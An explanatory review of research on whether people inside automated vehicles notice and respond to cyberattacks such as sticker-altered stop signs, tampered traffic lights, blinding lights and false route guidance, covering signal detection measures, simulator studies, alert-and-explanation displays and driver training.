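# Human Detection of Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles: Alerts, Explanations, False Alarms and Trust

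## What does it mean for a person to detect a cyberattack on an automated vehicle?

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes itself for at least part of a trip. It relies on cameras and other sensors, on software that interprets their data, and often on wireless messages from roadside equipment and other vehicles. An attacker can tamper with any of these. Most research on the problem concerns software that detects the tampering. A smaller body of work, much of it by psychologists and human-factors engineers, concerns whether the person in the car would realise that something is wrong and act in time.

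A self-driving car approaches a crossroads where somebody has stuck patches on the stop sign. The person inside can still read the sign easily, but the car's recognition software classifies it as a speed-limit sign, and the car drives through the junction without stopping. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated this misreading in 2018. It is unclear whether the person has detected an attack, because they may have seen the patches and assumed they were a prank, or felt the car fail to slow and blamed a software bug.

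The scene is possible, but less likely than early laboratory results suggested. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models from best-selling US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 test combinations, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an altered sign has to escape recognition throughout the approach.

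### From sensing to motion, and where an attack enters

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides the driving task into layers, four of which are relevant here. Localisation places the vehicle on a digital map. Perception finds the signs, lanes and other road users and predicts where those users will go. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. At the crossroads, a system working properly would locate the car just short of the junction, recognise the sign, plan a stop at the line and brake.

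An error near the start of this chain affects the car's driving only if it carries through to the end. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how far each kind of error could spread. In one case, a false reading creates a phantom vehicle some way ahead. Unless the other sensors outweigh that reading, the tracking software follows the phantom, the prediction software predicts a collision, and the planner orders hard braking. The person inside sees none of this and feels only the car braking hard on an empty road. The analysis assumes separate modules, so it leaves out "end-to-end" systems, in which one trained network goes most of the way from sensor data to driving commands. A passenger in one of those vehicles would feel the same braking, but it would be harder to locate where the error arose.

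Three types of attack affect different points in the chain. An infrastructure attack tampers with what the road system shows or sends to vehicles, such as a traffic signal. This happens before the vehicle senses anything, so its sensors may be working perfectly when they detect a green light that should be red. Vehicles can also receive wireless messages from roadside equipment (Abdo et al., 2023), and a false message may leave nothing at the roadside for a person to see.

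A perception attack makes the vehicle's sensors or recognition software misread something, miss something real or detect something that is not there. The patched stop sign belongs in this category, even though it is part of the road, because it still means the same thing to a human reader. In such an attack, the person has an advantage over the car and can compare the world outside with what the car does. The cause is easier to see in some attacks than in others. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks that include visible patches on signs, alterations that the human eye cannot detect, and others that take effect only in a car's headlights at night.

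An execution attack interferes with the vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration, so that the vehicle does not do what the situation calls for, even if its recognition and planning were correct. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews early security studies, which showed that outsiders could get into a car's internal network and the small computers on it.

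These definitions sort attacks by where they enter, which the person inside the car often cannot know. A car that runs a stop sign looks much the same whether its software missed the sign or something interfered with its brakes. Researchers also sort attacks differently. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026) uses the three categories in its title, which do not correspond neatly to infrastructure, perception and execution. Ban and Jeon (2025) discuss attacks that falsify the car's information display, for example with a bogus speed notification or a tampered collision warning. These attacks are hard to place in either scheme, and they also pose a practical problem because a warning of an attack would normally appear on that display.

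### Who may be watching

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The level determines who, if anyone, is expected to notice an attack.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver remains in charge and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must resume manual control when the car requests it, which researchers call a takeover. At Level 4 (high automation), anyone in the car is a passenger, and the car may be empty.

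At Level 3, a takeover request depends on the vehicle's systems registering that they have reached their limits, and a successful perception attack may produce no such signal. At the crossroads, the software has output a wrong answer, possibly with high confidence, so it makes no request and the person is still allowed to look away just when looking would help. Experiments do not always reproduce this situation. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) designed the online survey in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* around Level 3, but told participants that they needed to supervise the vehicle's behaviour, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty. Their participants were probably more watchful than the occupants of a real Level 3 car would be.

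A passenger in a Level 4 robotaxi usually cannot take the wheel, so acting on a suspected attack means at most asking the vehicle to stop or contacting the company that runs it. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Bryans and colleagues put 50 people through a simulated robotaxi ride during which cyberattacks occurred. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (2021) studied tampering with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. It left open how well drivers would notice the tampering, but pointed out that a driverless vehicle loses the check that a driver provides.

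### Five steps from noticing to acting

In this literature, "detection" can refer to any of several successive steps a person takes. It helps to distinguish five: noticing something odd, judging it to be an attack rather than a fault, understanding it, deciding to act, and acting in time.

Noticing is the least demanding form of detection. At the crossroads, a person can see the patches well before the junction, but the missing deceleration becomes apparent only when the car should already be slowing. A person who relies on the car's behaviour therefore notices the problem late.

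Judging the oddity to be an attack is much harder, because ordinary faults can look the same. Zhang, Luo and colleagues grade the errors that attacks produce by intensity, and the lowest grade is for errors that nobody can observe or tell apart from harmless faults. Serious failures also happen without an attacker. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, the software in an Uber test car registered a pedestrian about six seconds before the car struck her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". Someone watching from inside the car could not have ruled out an attack.

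The survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong shows that people can notice something odd without judging it to be an attack. Its 100 participants clearly rated images of an altered stop sign and an altered road surface differently from clean ones. Yet of the 57 who then watched a video of a car overshooting an altered stop sign, only three explicitly mentioned that the sign was malicious. Several viewers of a second video, in which a patch on the road led the car out of its lane, thought the patch was ice.

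In the first few seconds, a driver can brake and avoid a collision without knowing whether a fault or an attack caused the problem. The cause matters afterwards, when the driver has to decide whether to switch the automation back on, whether to believe the display and whether to report the event. The right decisions are different for a fault that a restart would clear and an attack that is still in progress.

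Understanding an attack means knowing what it affects and what is likely to follow. Someone who understands that the car misreads altered signs would expect trouble at the next altered sign, but not necessarily in lane keeping. Much of this is part of situation awareness, which human-factors researchers define as perceiving what is happening on the road, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver can have good situation awareness without ever thinking that someone is attacking the car.

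Deciding to act depends heavily on what the person thinks the car can handle. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the vehicle and how reliable it is. People who trust it too much leave its errors uncorrected, while those who trust it too little keep taking over when it is driving well. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, measured part of this mismatch by showing 205 people a normal stop sign and one maliciously altered with patches. The participants were recruited through a university's participant pool and were about 22 years old on average. On a five-point scale, their agreement averaged 4.92 that the altered image showed a stop sign and 4.15 that current AI would classify it as one. The recognition software in the work that the alteration came from had classified none of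 the altered signs correctly. Participants rated still pictures and only one altered sign, so the ratings cannot show what anyone would do on the road, but they do suggest how a person could notice the patches and see no reason to brake.

Whether a person can act in time depends on distance as well as attention. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if a person takes three seconds to get from noticing an attack to braking, the car travels about 42 metres before the brakes take effect. The person's action also has to work, which a security measure can prevent. In *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles*, Linkov, Zámečník and colleagues (2019) give the example of a measure that locks the steering wheel so that neither the attacker nor the driver can turn it.

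Studies seldom cover all five steps. Online surveys usually measure noticing and judging by having participants rate images or short clips. Some also ask whether participants would take over, but they can't test whether participants would brake in time. Zhang, Chen and Xiong measured understanding by asking an open question about what had happened in the video. Driving-simulator studies come closer to measuring the last step. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, examined situation awareness and takeover performance at Level 3, while Petkac recorded eye movements and vehicle control. Wang, Parker and colleagues also used simulated driving to assess training and warning systems. However, a prompt takeover does not prove that the driver suspected an attack, nor does correctly answering "attack" in a survey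 prove that the same person would have braked.

### Hits, false alarms and the two measures built on them

When a study asks people whether an attack is under way, there are two kinds of correct answer and two kinds of error. A hit is a real attack that the person reports, and a miss is one they don't. A false alarm is a person's report of an attack when there is none, and a correct rejection is a report of no attack when there is none.

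The hit rate on its own says little, since a person who cries "attack" at every junction will never miss one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, deals with this by combining the hit rate H with the false-alarm rate F. It assumes that every driving situation gives the person some amount of evidence for an attack. The amount varies along a bell curve, and the curve for real attacks sits higher than the curve for normal driving. The person says "attack" whenever the evidence passes a personal cut-off. Two quantities then describe the performance:

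d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the person tells attacks from normal driving, however readily they say "attack", and 0 means guessing. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off. Negative values mean the person says "attack" readily.

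An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose people watch 200 clips, 100 with an attack and 100 without. Without a warning display, they report 80 of the attacks and raise 30 false alarms. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ is about 1.37. They then get one of two warning displays, A or B.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
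| No display | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 150 |
| Display A | 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.36 | −0.60 | 143 |
| Display B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 170 |

Both displays raise the hit rate to 0.90, so a study that reported only hits would rank them equal. Display A makes people readier to say "attack" without changing their sensitivity, so they gain ten hits but also raise 17 more false alarms. Display B improves their ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart. Display A may still be useful, because a missed attack may do far more harm than a needless intervention, but that depends on how harmful each error is and how rare attacks are.

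A false alert is a warning on a display of an attack that isn't happening. It comes from the attack detector, the software that looks for signs of an attack and triggers the alert. Many papers call this a "false alarm" too, which confuses it with a person's false alarm, the mistaken judgment that an attack is happening. Either can occur without the other. A driver might get a false alert, check the road and correctly conclude that all is well, or might take a swerve around a pothole for sabotage when there was no alert.

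Estimating d′ and c requires situations without an attack, and many experiments include too few. A simulator drive with one attack gives a hit or a miss for each driver but no usable false-alarm rate. Agreement ratings, such as those collected by Garcia and colleagues and by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, do not give d′ directly.

What d′ measures also depends on which attack-free situations the researchers choose. If they show only smooth, uneventful driving, a participant can score well by calling every oddity an attack, so d′ measures how well people notice that something is wrong. If they include ordinary faults, such as a car braking hard because of a dirty sensor, the participant has to tell faults from attacks, so d′ measures how well people judge whether an attack is the cause. The second test is harder, so a d′ of 2 on it would be a much stronger result than the same score on the first.

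## Which attacks do people notice without help?

Only a few studies have exposed people to an attack on a vehicle without giving them a display that warns of it. These studies generally lack the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′, but they show how many people noticed something odd, how many acted on it and, in some cases, what people thought had caused it.

### Four attacks in a Level 2 simulator

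The most detailed counts come from a master's thesis at Colorado State University. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tested 20 drivers aged 21 to 48 in a simulated Level 2 car. The drivers set the speed to 55 mph (about 89 km/h) and switched on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the experiment was about cybersecurity. Each person completed four drives of about four minutes in random order, with a different attack towards the end of each.

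In one drive, the car did not respond to a stop sign that somebody had put stickers on. No pedestrians were near the sign. In another, the traffic lights at a crossroads switched between green and red every two seconds while other vehicles were entering from the side roads. A third attack repeatedly blacked out the instrument panel. In the fourth, a bright light blocked the driver's view through the windscreen for five seconds at a time and blinded the car's sensors. After about 30 seconds of this, the car would hit a person in the road unless the driver stopped it.

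Under the earlier definitions, the stickers and the blinding light are perception attacks, and the traffic light is an infrastructure attack. The flickering panel, like other attacks on the car's display, fits none of the three types.

After each drive, participants answered four multiple-choice questions, and the number they got right was their situation-awareness score. One question asked what unusual situation they had noticed in the last minute, and Aliebrahimi counted a correct answer as awareness of the attack. The other three asked about the rest of the scene, such as the colour of the car behind or where a pedestrian would have been a few seconds later.

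| Attack (20 drivers each) | Noticed it | Stopped the car | Noticed it but did not stop | Mean situation-awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling traffic light | 19 | 14 | 6 | 1.70 |
| Blinding light | 19 | 13 | 7 | 2.55 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 | 8 | 1.60 |
| Flickering instrument panel | 19 | 0 | 19 | 2.05 |

People noticed the attack in 72 of the 80 drives and stopped in 37. They braked without stopping in eight more and changed lane in one. In the other 34 they did nothing, and nine of those drives ended in a crash.

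The figures for noticing are probably too high. After the stop-sign drive, participants were offered "Physical change of stop sign" as an answer, and recognising the right answer is easier than volunteering it. Answering a question about unusual events would also have made them more alert on the next drive. Randomising the order spreads that effect across the four attacks but doesn't remove it.

The stopping figures also need careful reading, because Aliebrahimi treated a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, reasoning that the vehicle was compromised. That is easy to accept for the traffic light, but less obvious for a flickering panel in a car that is otherwise driving normally, where a driver might sensibly continue to the next safe place to pull over. Nobody stopped for the panel, which shows that nobody thought the problem urgent, and that may have been a fair judgement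 given what they could see.

The stop-sign drive is the most informative of the four. Of the 15 people who noticed that the sign had changed, seven stopped. Of the five who did not notice, three stopped anyway, apparently because they saw that the car was not going to. The groups are far too small to compare rates, but the results do not suggest that seeing the stickers made people more likely to brake. This may be partly due to the set-up, because many real cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping do not respond to stop signs, and a driver who knew this would also have to brake for a sign without stickers.

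The situation-awareness scores include the question about the attack. Without that question, the average scores out of three were 1.60 for the blinding light, 1.10 for the panel, 0.85 for the stop sign and 0.75 for the traffic light. In the traffic-light drive, nearly everyone knew that something was wrong with the lights, but their answers about the rest of the scene were no better than guesses. The attack may have absorbed their attention, or the questions may have been harder, since each drive had its own. Aliebrahimi found that scores in the blinding-light drive were significantly higher than in each of the others, but used a test meant for separate groups of people, even though the same 20 people did every drive.

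Aliebrahimi also concluded that people who knew more about cybersecurity had better situation awareness. Participants more familiar with the term "man-in-the-middle" (an attacker secretly intercepting messages between two parties) scored higher in the blinding-light drive, and those more familiar with "spoofing" (faking the source of a message) scored higher at the traffic light. The evidence for a general link is thin. About seven of the 28 combinations of survey item and drive in the thesis were significant, and the analysis split 20 people into as many as five levels of familiarity. One of the reported results can't be right as printed, because an F value of 1.2 with 4 and 11 degrees of freedom does not give a p value of .01. Even if the link is real, people who know about spoofing may differ from others in education or interest in technology. The tests also used questionnaire scores,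 so they don't show whether knowledgeable drivers were more likely to stop.

### Seeing an altered sign and expecting the car to misread it

To take over before the car makes a mistake, a driver has to see an altered object and realise that it could fool the car. Zhang, Chen and Xiong asked their 100 online participants about both. On a seven-point scale, people rated how clearly they could make out the stop sign or lane lines in each image, how well the AI would detect them, and how safely a human and the AI would drive there.

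They generally rated the AI below themselves, and lower for altered images than for clean ones. But its average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale even for altered images, so on balance people still expected it to cope. They expected the AI to do worse than a human at recognising the altered stop sign, but they did not expect this for the road with a dirty-looking patch on it. In the videos shown later in the survey, the patch sent the car across the road into a truck. Familiarity may explain the difference, since drivers often see dirty roads and know that they can usually drive over them.

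People who watched the videos also tended to miss a violation that did no visible harm. Of the 57 people who watched the car overshoot the altered stop sign, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign. Only 13 wrote that it had failed to stop or that a human had stepped in (an answer could count under both headings). Zhang, Chen and Xiong suggest that viewers may not have seen the overshoot as an error because it is so common among human drivers. They add that the size and angle of the sign in the video may have made the alteration hard to see. Asked what the car should have told the driver, 25 of the 57 gave answers suggesting that they did not see why anyone would need to take over, although the question referred to a stop-sign violation. Nineteen of the 57 wanted some kind of alert, compared with 34 of the 43 people who had watched the crash.

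Garcia and colleagues found a similar gap with a single sign. Their participants rated the AI 4.50 out of 5 on average for a clean stop sign and 4.15 for the altered one, so they understood that the alteration would make the task harder but thought the effect would be small. Participants with more trust in AI for driving also rated it higher on the altered sign, although the correlation was weak (0.27). Those who said they understood AI well were no better at spotting the weakness.

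That study used one plainly visible alteration. A follow-up, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used 11 types of road sign, each in four versions. One version was untouched, one had visible alterations, one had alterations so faint that it looked almost identical to the original, and one had its pixels scrambled until it was barely recognisable as a sign. The analysis covered 166 people recruited online in the United States, who rated on a seven-point scale how well they and "current AI technology" could identify each image.

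Averaged over both sets of ratings, the untouched and faintly altered signs each scored 6.16, the visibly altered ones 6.15 and the scrambled ones 2.54. Participants rated themselves slightly above the AI overall. Garcia, Chen and colleagues had predicted that people would overestimate the AI most when the alteration was hard to see, but the gap between the two ratings did not depend significantly on the type of alteration. The simplest explanation is that participants assumed the car could read the signs they could read themselves, and no others.

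In the earlier study, a visible alteration lowered people's rating of the AI. The format may explain the difference. People who see one clean and one altered stop sign are likely to compare them, while people who work through 88 shuffled images twice may stop looking for differences. The follow-up took 55 minutes on average, and its authors acknowledge that fatigue may have affected the results. They also excluded 64 of the original 230 participants, 34 of them for suspected use of automated tools to fill in the survey.

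Whether these people were wrong about AI depends on which AI they had in mind. Both studies judged the answers against laboratory software that misread every sign altered in this way. But published sign-hiding attacks seldom worked on the commercial car models that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, so a person who expects a typical car to read a stickered stop sign will usually be right. Still, UC Irvine (2025) reported that coloured stickers could make signs undetectable to the software in some vehicles and make others register signs that did not exist. People seem not to realise that a particular car could fail to read a sign they can read perfectly well, and knowing this would prompt them to watch for the failure.

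All of these ratings came from people looking at pictures. Garcia, Chen and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether people detect the alterations themselves in realistic driving. Aliebrahimi's stop-sign driving study comes closest, and a quarter of its drivers missed a plainly visible change.

### Horns, warning lights and missing directions

Other researchers have tested attacks on parts of the car that the driver can see or hear directly. Zhang, Petit and Roberts (2019), in *A Simulator Study on Drivers' Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks*, exposed ten people to unexpected attacks in a simulator. As Aliebrahimi describes it, the car was driving autonomously when the horn sounded with no other vehicle around, a check-engine light came on, or the car went out of control. Participants identified the problem correctly and acted on it when they could both see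 and hear its effect. Half of them pulled over for the check-engine light.

That is five people out of ten, compared with none out of 20 for Aliebrahimi's flickering panel. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. One possible reason for the difference is that drivers have learned that a check-engine light indicates a fault that may need attention, but haven't been taught what a flickering panel means. If so, half of the participants believed the attacker's false warning and pulled over. That was a sensible reaction to the light, but it doesn't show that they suspected tampering. The participants knew little about vehicle cybersecurity and thought an attack on their own car unlikely.

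Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied differences between drivers in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*. They put 32 people through a series of simulated drives and measured each person's speed change, acceleration and reaction time after each attack. Participants also completed questionnaires about traffic violations and sensation seeking, the appetite for intense or risky experiences. People who scored higher on sensation seeking tended to respond less riskily and potentially more safely, contrary to what the researchers expected. The driving scenario, gender and record of violations also mattered for certain attacks.

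What this means for detection is unclear. Half of the participants had received cybersecurity training beforehand, so only 16 faced the attacks unprepared. The measures also begin with the driver's reaction, so a driver who slows down quickly may have noticed the attack sooner or may just be quicker to brake whenever anything unexpected happens.

Fan He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada have studied attacks that distract the driver. The university's *Protecting autonomous vehicle drivers from cyberattacks* reports that they first modelled reactions to unexpected hazard lights and sudden changes in radio volume. These had a moderate effect on driving performance, but the risk rose when an attack involved more complex information, such as a navigation task. In the second phase, 94 adults used an online driving simulation built around the console of a Tesla Model 3. When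 GPS information went missing or distracting notifications appeared on the screen, participants tended to stop driving and seek help from roadside assistance or the emergency services.

This result may differ from the flickering-panel result because losing the directions interrupts something the driver is trying to do, while a car with a flickering panel carries on towards its destination. People also have less reason to keep driving in an online simulation, where there is no traffic behind them and they have no appointment to miss. The university's news article gives no rates for either phase, so it supports only the general point that people notice when a function they are using disappears. The researchers concluded that drivers lack both the knowledge and the tools to respond effectively to cyberattacks.

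### What makes an attack noticeable

Four features explain most of these results: a visible or audible cue, a breach of a rule the person knows, a consequence that follows quickly, and the lack of an innocent explanation. The cue largely determines whether people notice anything. The breach and the consequence have more to do with whether they act, and the lack of an innocent explanation has more to do with whether they suspect an attack.

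The Colorado counts are consistent with larger cues being easier to notice. Nineteen of 20 drivers noticed each of the three conspicuous attacks: a flashing traffic light, a blinding light and a panel going black. Five drivers missed the stickers, which silently changed a small part of the scene.

The panel shows that a strong cue was not enough to make people act. At the traffic light, by contrast, drivers knew the rule and could see vehicles crossing in front of them. Aliebrahimi attributes the high rate of stopping there to experience, since drivers know what can happen if they enter a junction without a steady green light. The altered stop sign also involved a familiar rule, but nobody was near the sign and fewer people stopped. The blinding light fits this pattern less well. The glare hid the person in the road, so drivers could not see the consequence coming, but 13 of them still stopped,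 probably because losing sight of the road was alarming enough. The seven who noticed the light and let the car continue appear to have assumed that its sensors could still detect what was ahead, which Aliebrahimi interprets as a sign of overtrust.

Nearly every attack in these studies could be mistaken for something innocent. Low sun can dazzle a driver, a loose connection can make a panel flicker, and traffic signals break down. In the survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 28 of the 43 people who saw the car swerve into a truck attributed it to some error or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Both answers were correct but incomplete. The AI did misread the road surface, but these viewers had no reason to think that someone had deliberately caused the error.

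People can be more willing to take over during one attack than another, yet less likely to recognise it as an attack. Those who watched the crash video were more inclined to say they would have taken over than those who watched the stop-sign video. They were also slightly less inclined to say an attack was the cause, and they rated an accident as more likely. On average, neither group believed it had watched an attack. The crash probably explains both differences, because it made the danger obvious and made the scene look like an ordinary accident on a slippery road.

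The same caution applies to the 14 drivers who stopped at the cycling traffic light, because they would also have stopped at a broken one. A driver who thinks a signal is faulty has no reason to distrust the next one. Peterman reports in *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?*, an article about the experiment, that some participants thought the attack was a problem with the car, and that others did not respond because they were barely aware that such attacks were possible.

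This explanation was fitted to the results afterward, and no study has tested it directly. Aliebrahimi's four attacks differ in all of these features, so it is impossible to tell how much each feature contributed. A better-controlled experiment would keep the attack the same and change one feature of the situation, for example by showing the same altered stop sign with and without cross traffic, or the same swerve on a dry summer road and on an icy one.

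### Attacks on the route

Navigation is a useful test of the account because an attack on it can lack all four features. The Waterloo participants lost their GPS information, which leaves an obvious gap on the screen, but when the information is false, the map still shows a position and the directions still sound normal. The car obeys every traffic rule, and the consequence is a longer journey or a wrong destination some time later. People could attribute an odd detour to congestion or roadworks. The account therefore predicts that few people would notice, and some security research supports this. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) cites work from 2018 showing that attackers could manipulate road navigation systems without users being aware of it.

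Ka and Ukkusuri themselves modelled what happens when false guidance continues for weeks. They simulated the traffic of a small road network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, for 200 days, with an attack from day 51 to day 100. The attack makes routes through certain busy roads look faster than they are. If such a route really takes a time c, the guidance shows

I = (1 − γ)c

where γ is the intensity of the attack, between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.3, a 20-minute route appears to take 14 minutes.

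At the end of each simulated day, the model compares the guidance with travellers' actual journey times. If the average error for a group of travellers is more than six minutes, the guidance counts as a failure and the group relies on it less the next day. Otherwise, the guidance counts as accurate. Trust falls faster after a failure than it recovers after a success.

In a mild attack, with γ at 0.3, the guidance is wrong by less than three minutes on average on the first day, and trust never falls. Total travel time rises by 6.0 per cent, close to the 6.2 per cent rise when the researchers hold trust constant. In a severe attack, with γ at 0.7, the errors are large enough that travellers stop trusting the guidance and rely on their own experience again. Total travel time then rises by only 2.8 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent if they had kept following the guidance. The change from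 one outcome to the other happens at a γ of about 0.5. A mild attack can therefore do more lasting harm than a severe one, because travellers have no reason to stop following the guidance.

These simulations involved no human participants, and the result depends on an assumed six-minute tolerance. In a separate 2025 study, Ka and Ukkusuri examined how sensitive users' behaviour is to route-guidance attacks, but they describe the trust settings in this model as illustrative. Real travellers would also vary more than the model allows, with some giving up on the guidance after one bad journey and others never checking it. Losing trust is also not the same as detecting an attack, because the simulated travellers learn only that the directions are poor, which could also result from a badly maintained map.

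Someone who drives the same road every day could notice an attack sooner, because they know how long the trip should take and which way the car should turn. Automation makes people less likely to compare the trip with what they expect. In the model, travellers in connected and automated vehicles rely on the guidance most heavily. When the researchers hold trust constant and set γ to 0.7, raising the share of these travellers from none to all increases the extra travel time from 29 to 66.5 per cent. A passenger in an unfamiliar city has no usual route to compare with, and would have to check the journey against an independent map to notice anything wrong.

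## Is an alert with an explanation better than an alert alone?

Many people in these studies noticed something odd but assumed it was an ordinary fault or expected the car to handle it. A warning display could correct those assumptions. An alert-only display just warns of a suspected attack, while an alert-plus-explanation display also shows what seems wrong or why, for example that the car has found no stop sign where its map shows one.

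In *Explanations Help*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared an alert alone with an alert plus an explanation across infrastructure, perception and execution attacks. Du, a co-author, describes the work online as research on explainable AI and human-AI teaming during cyberattacks, but gives no results. Without the paper's results, the question remains open here. There is still some related evidence, and there are reasons to expect an explanation to help more with some attacks than others.

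After watching the videos of the altered stop sign and the dirty-looking road, some survey participants wanted the car to tell the driver what the problem was as well as sound an alert. One suggested a message that the car was having difficulty telling whether there was a stop sign, and another wanted a message that something was impairing its assessment of the road surface. These requests show what people think would help, which may not be what actually helps. They also assume that the car can detect that it is having difficulty, which it may not during a perception attack. The explanation would then have to come from a separate attack detector, such as one that compares the camera's output with a map.

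The value of an explanation depends on what the person can already see. When a traffic light is attacked, a driver who gets only an alert has to search the whole scene, while a driver who also gets a message about the light knows what to check. A message about a stop sign altered with stickers helps in the same way.

An execution attack is different because the passenger feels the car's motion but can't directly see the commands behind it. If the car fails to slow, a message that the brakes are not responding to the planner's commands gives the passenger information they can't get by watching the road. An explanation might therefore add most in this case, though it would also be harder to verify, since the passenger can confirm that the car isn't slowing but not that the planner ordered it to.

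In a Level 3 simulator study, Li and colleagues assigned different attacks and explanation conditions to different groups of drivers. The benefit of explanations appeared to vary with the type of attack, though the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

Explanations are less clearly helpful when the alert is false. If the display names a particular sign or signal, the driver can look at it and may see that nothing is wrong, whereas a bare alert doesn't tell the driver where to look. But a specific reason can also make a false alert more convincing, especially when the driver can't check it. Wrong explanations may also make people doubt the car's driving. In *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 participants, wrong explanations lowered ratings of the car's driving ability even though the driving was identical.

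### What a fair comparison has to separate

An explanation may raise detection scores by making people more willing to believe the display, without making them better at judging the road. Suppose the attack detector triggers an alert in 80 of 100 clips that contain an attack and in 20 of 100 that don't. A participant who answers "attack" exactly when an alert appears has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, which gives a d′ of 1.68 even if they never watch the road.

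Now suppose that people doubt a bare alert and ignore it at random half the time. Their hit rate falls to 0.40 and their false-alarm rate to 0.10, which gives a d′ of about 1.03. If an explanation leads them to accept every alert, d′ rises to 1.68, although they are still not using their own judgement. A score above 1.68 would be better evidence that they were combining the display with what they saw, by rejecting some false alerts or catching attacks that the detector missed.

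An experiment can test whether adding an explanation helps only if it includes both false alerts and attacks that trigger no alert. If an alert appears in every attack clip and in no others, participants can get a perfect score just by reading the display. The results also need to distinguish the display's false alerts from participants' false alarms. If a display performs badly "in false-alarm scenarios", people might be believing its false alerts, or they might have come to distrust it after seeing them.

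Questions about understanding have a similar weakness. If the display shows a message that the car has misread a sign, a participant asked what went wrong can repeat the message without understanding it. A harder test would be to ask participants what the car is likely to do at the next altered sign, or whether its lane keeping is still reliable. Their answers would show whether they could use the explanation in a situation it didn't describe.

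Even a well-balanced online comparison would leave the value of explanations in a moving car uncertain. Participants who know the study is about attacks, and who see one every few clips, have more reason to believe an alert than a driver who may never encounter an attack. They can also read the explanation without controlling a vehicle. On the road, reading would take time a driver may need to brake, so a short alert followed by an explanation once the car is under control might work better than showing both at once. Trust ratings collected after a video would also not show whether the same person would switch the automation back on.

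The quality of the explanation also matters. Researchers who stage an attack know what is wrong and can explain it clearly and correctly, but a detector in a real car may detect only that the camera and the map disagree. That could mean that someone altered a sign, the lens is dirty, or the road authority removed a sign last week.

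## Do warnings and training change what drivers do during an attack?

Drivers who notice an attack do not always respond to it. In the Colorado simulator, 19 of 20 drivers noticed the instrument panel flickering, but none of them stopped. Researchers have tried to change drivers' responses by training them before the drive, warning them during the attack, or telling them exactly what to do if one occurs. The most detailed results come from people who were driving manually and already had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Someone in an automated vehicle would be less ready to respond.

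### Training and warnings in the Massachusetts simulator

The main experiment on training and warnings took place at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, used video to record what the drivers did, such as checking mirrors and pulling over. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, analysed speed and braking. The two papers share participants. Both describe 32 people aged 18 to 26, with the same average age and gender mix, and the later paper cites the earlier one when introducing the experiment. The driving-style study described earlier, *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, also analysed this group, so agreement between the three papers is not replication.

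Eight people received training, eight received warnings, eight received both and eight received neither. All 32 drove an ordinary car on a simulated rural road with a 35 mph limit and faced three attacks in the same order. In the first drive, a siren sounded with no emergency vehicle in sight. In the second, the check-engine and airbag lights flashed on and off. In the third, the only execution attack of the three, the experimenter took control and made the car weave between lanes.

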